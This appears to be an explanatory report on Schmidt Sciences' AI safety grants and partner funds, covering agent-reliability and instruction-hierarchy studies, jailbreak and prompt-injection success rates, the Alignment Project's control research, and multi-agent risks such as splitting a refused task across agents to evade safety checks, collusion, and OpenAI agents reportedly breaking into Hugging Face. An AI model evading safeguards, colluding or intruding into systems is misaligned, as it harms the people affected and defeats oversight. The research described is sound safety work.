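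They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has general assistant tasks such as searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

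One of their 12 metrics, outcome consistency, measures differences that an average score can hide. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three attempts out of five scores 0.04. An agent that always passes the same half of the tasks has the same 50% accuracy as one that passes each task half the time, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second of 0. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but could never rely on the second.

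Reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents generally handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when someone reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

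Reliability lagged in all three companies' models, so the cause is probably not how one company trains its models. But Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and just one software setup for each. They also had only 26 usable tasks on τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50.

Such errors can distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and the agents' calibration improved once the faulty tasks were removed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. The tasks it passed were impossible by design, and the benchmark counted leaving the bookings unchanged as success.

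In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) at Ohio State, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI tried to improve models as well as test them. They credit only Schmidt Sciences, and their title closely matches a project on the inference-time list. Ohio State's $92,364 award for safety at inference time may have funded the work.

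The paper is about whose instructions a model should follow. A company that runs a chatbot gives it standing instructions, which should take priority over anything a user types. Models often fail to follow this priority, and users can exploit that to get them to break safety rules.

The researchers assembled 7,192 training examples, about half of which contained conflicting instructions. In one, the standing instructions required at least eight highlighted sections, while the user asked for no special formatting. The model had to reason about which instruction took priority, and it earned a reward if its answer obeyed the standing instructions. A simple program could check the answer, so training did not require another model to judge it.

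After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, handled conflicting instructions correctly 63% of the time, up from 46%. The training examples had nothing to do with safety. Even so, when the researchers put safety rules in the standing instructions, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around such rules) fell from 64% to 41%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker could still defeat the model with a little persistence.

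The method may help the strongest models less. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest model tested, already got 91% on conflicting instructions when told to consider which had priority, and training added less than two points. Zheng and colleagues did not train any model above 35 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help frontier models. Training made another model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, better at resisting jailbreaks, but attacks that placed malicious instructions in its input succeeded more often, rising from about 40% to 58%. The researchers also warn that someone could use the same technique to train a model to ignore its rules.

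### Awards from the 2026 call

By mid-November 2026, Schmidt Sciences had not publicly named any recipients from its 2026 call or disclosed any award amounts, although its decisions were due in the summer. The news on its home page, which ran through October 28, included other AI awards, such as 28 new AI2050 fellowships and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities.

It may still have chosen the projects already. The Tech Policy Lab did not announce Caliskan's 2025 award until April 2026, so news of a grant can come long after its round. The new awards could also change the program considerably, since two grants of $5 million would cost as much as all 27 projects in the first round.

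## How does the program work with governments, AI companies and other funders?

Besides running its own calls, Schmidt Sciences takes part in three funds with governments, AI companies and other philanthropies. The largest is the Alignment Project, launched on July 30, 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. On the same day, Schmidt Sciences announced that it was joining and said that this built on the work of its AI Safety Science program.

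### The Alignment Project

The project began with over £15 million (about $20 million). The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists nine partners besides UK AISI. Four are public or research bodies: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organization CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA. The others are Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

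The money is for research on control, which means stopping an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and on alignment, which means building systems that do not try. Joining the Alignment Project let Schmidt Sciences support a wider range of work on making models safer than its own program invited before 2026.

Researchers can receive grants of up to £1 million (about $1.3 million). AWS also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, for experiments too large for most universities to run. Private investors can also put venture capital into startups that sell alignment tools. UK AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, which gives them less freedom than Schmidt Sciences' yearly gifts would.

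The advisory board that guides the project's strategy includes Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln of Boston University. The other members are Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar of New York University. In their statements for UK AISI, Goldwasser and Lincoln endorse the search for provable guarantees of alignment. Schmidt Sciences was more doubtful in 2024, when it left most formal verification out of its own agenda.

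### The first round

Applicants had until September 10, 2025, to describe their problem, deliverables and budget in no more than 1,200 words. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and team strength, and shortlisted 101.

Each shortlisted team then worked with a research sponsor to improve its plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. That is under 8 percent of all applicants but about 59 percent of the shortlist, so most applicants were rejected on the basis of the short first application.

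UK AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025. The government announced the awards on February 20, 2026, at the end of an AI summit in India. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the additional £12 million. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders also joined, but the announcement doesn't list their individual contributions. Divided equally, £27 million would give each project about £450,000.

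The projects draw on many subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimizer, the part of training that adjusts a model step by step. Today's optimizers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might make it possible to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

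The fund that Bengio advises also gave a grant to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for its work on Scientist AI. He may have had no say in the award, because the board's stated job is strategy and the application rules assign the final assessment to a separate panel. UK AISI's announcement does not mention his dual role or how UK AISI handled it.

The government said that a second round would open in summer 2026, but it does not seem to have opened. By August, UK AISI said on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programs.

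### What Schmidt Sciences contributed

Schmidt Sciences has not published how much it gave to the Alignment Project, or whether it gave money, help in kind or both. Its share could be several million pounds or very little. Its announcement, the government's two press releases and UK AISI's account of the first round give no figure for it. Amounts have been published only for AWS, which provided computing credits, and OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences is one of about 16 backers, so neither the £27 million nor the 60 projects can be credited to it alone.

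### The joint call on interacting agents

Schmidt Sciences opened a call for research on June 11, 2026, with Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call, which is worth up to $10 million in total.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) points out that most safety evaluations examine one model at a time. The partners expect that millions of agents belonging to different organizations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, and a group may do things that none of its members would do alone. For example, someone could take a task that any well-trained agent would refuse, split it into harmless-looking steps, and give each step to a different agent. Every agent might pass its own safety check because none would see the whole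 task.

The call has four research areas. The first is building realistic test environments, which Schmidt Sciences regards as the main bottleneck because researchers can't easily compare methods without them. The second is the basic science of agent networks, such as whether new abilities appear suddenly as a group grows. The third is the infrastructure that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments. Reputation is harder to establish for agents than for people, since an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy, but one agent might be able to inspect another's code before trusting its promise. The fourth is oversight, including how to detect collusion and how to trace a failure back to the agent that caused it.

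Schmidt Sciences and its partners excluded research on single agents, which the program funds elsewhere. They also excluded methods that need one party to control all the agents, and simple games with no credible link to real deployments. The last exclusion rules out much classical game theory unless researchers can show that their results apply to agents with tools and memory.

Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work or $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, over one to two years. At the maximum grant sizes, $10 million would fund about 33 smaller projects or 10 larger ones. Reviewers also had to consider whether the market was likely to solve the problem anyway, which was not a separate criterion in the program's own 2026 call.

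Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations and answers applicants' questions. Its 10 percent limit on indirect costs applies only to projects it funds, and each partner can attach its own conditions to the awards it funds. The partners therefore seem to be dividing up the winning projects, at least in part, rather than pooling all their money. They have not published how much each will pay.

Applications closed on August 8, and the partners expected to announce awards in the autumn. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

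### The AI Safety Fund

Schmidt Sciences has also supported the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 and has over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Those four companies founded the Forum, an industry body that took over the fund after its previous manager, a nonprofit, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

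### Can the research be independent?

OpenAI offered model access for the program's first round. Kolter, one of the first grantees, sits on OpenAI's board and advises the Alignment Project, which OpenAI later helped to fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS also back that project. Google DeepMind co-funds the call on interacting agents, and the call's agenda draws partly on a Google DeepMind paper.

Researchers who need a company's money or models may be less critical of it. They may also avoid certain questions from the start, which would be much harder to detect. A company that provides a model through an API (a service that lets researchers send it prompts and read its replies) can also set the terms of access or withdraw it.

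Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth, even when they don't fund it directly. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Schmidt Sciences could have a similar problem because of Eric Schmidt's investments.

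The grantmaker Austin Chen is more concerned about the money disappearing. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost most of their value within two years, and suspects that some of the largest safety donors are heavily invested in AI. One person Chen consulted replied that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less then. That seems too relaxed to me as a general answer, since existing models would still be in use after a crash.

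The reasons for accepting company support are mostly practical. Nobody can test a closed commercial model without access to it, and universities have few resources of their own, as Schmidt Sciences argued at the launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* likewise says that work needing frontier models and a lot of computing is often difficult for outsiders. But OpenAI mainly praises independent researchers for conceptual and exploratory work. If outsiders kept to theory while companies studied their own best models, there would be less of the independent testing critics want. Giving university researchers access, as OpenAI did for the first grantees, helps prevent that.

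OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project did not influence the selection process and only allowed more of the already vetted proposals to be funded. This is plausible, because UK AISI had designed the process and taken applications months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI's statement does not cover Anthropic or AWS, which were partners from the beginning. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. It does not explain how much those scores count, and UK AISI did not say in its account of the first round whether any company had scored applications.

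The agenda for the joint call raises a similar question. It asks researchers to test and strengthen existing infrastructure for agents, such as A2A, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, and treats attempts to replace established systems as less promising. The stated reason, that widely used systems are hard to replace, is sensible enough. The preference also happens to suit Google, although researchers who test A2A thoroughly could well find embarrassing flaws in it.

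None of these critics identifies a case in which a company changed, softened or blocked research that Schmidt Sciences helped to fund. The program's published work is mild evidence against softening. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini came out worst in the OpenAgentSafety tests. But published papers can't reveal which projects researchers never proposed, so they provide little evidence of whether anything influenced the choice of subjects.

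Even with independence from funders, the companies would still control access to their systems. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports that some researchers questioned how well voluntary coalitions could keep up with the technology while the most powerful systems remained largely in private hands.

### How large is the program?

The program was large for its field when it began. Schmidt Sciences' first round was about $10 million. Open Philanthropy, then the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an estimate in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* by Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Open Philanthropy.

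Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving and now makes much larger grants. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit about a month old that does rigorous alignment research. Berger called this Coefficient's biggest technical AI safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The sums below cover whole funds or grants, with pounds converted to approximate dollars.

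| Fund or grant | Announced | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences' first round | February 2025 | About $10 million | 27 projects |
| Schmidt Sciences' inference-time round | Call opened March 2025 | At most $10 million, if awards kept to the limit | 20 projects |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 2024 | $79 million | A research program |
| Alignment Project, all partners | July 2025, enlarged February 2026 | $36 million | 60 projects |
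| Joint call on interacting agents, all partners | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Not announced |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | July 2026 | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | One nonprofit |

The Resolution grant is at least eight times the likely total of Schmidt Sciences' first two rounds, and the guaranteed part alone is more than five times that total. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

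Resolution, however, plans to build a single large team, with plenty of computing power and salaries well above academic levels. Schmidt Sciences spreads its money over dozens of university groups, where a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for students and experiments under a professor whose salary the university already covers. Its grants probably pay for more small studies per dollar, but they can't easily support research that needs many specialists working together full time. The program's larger 2026 awards might support some of that research.
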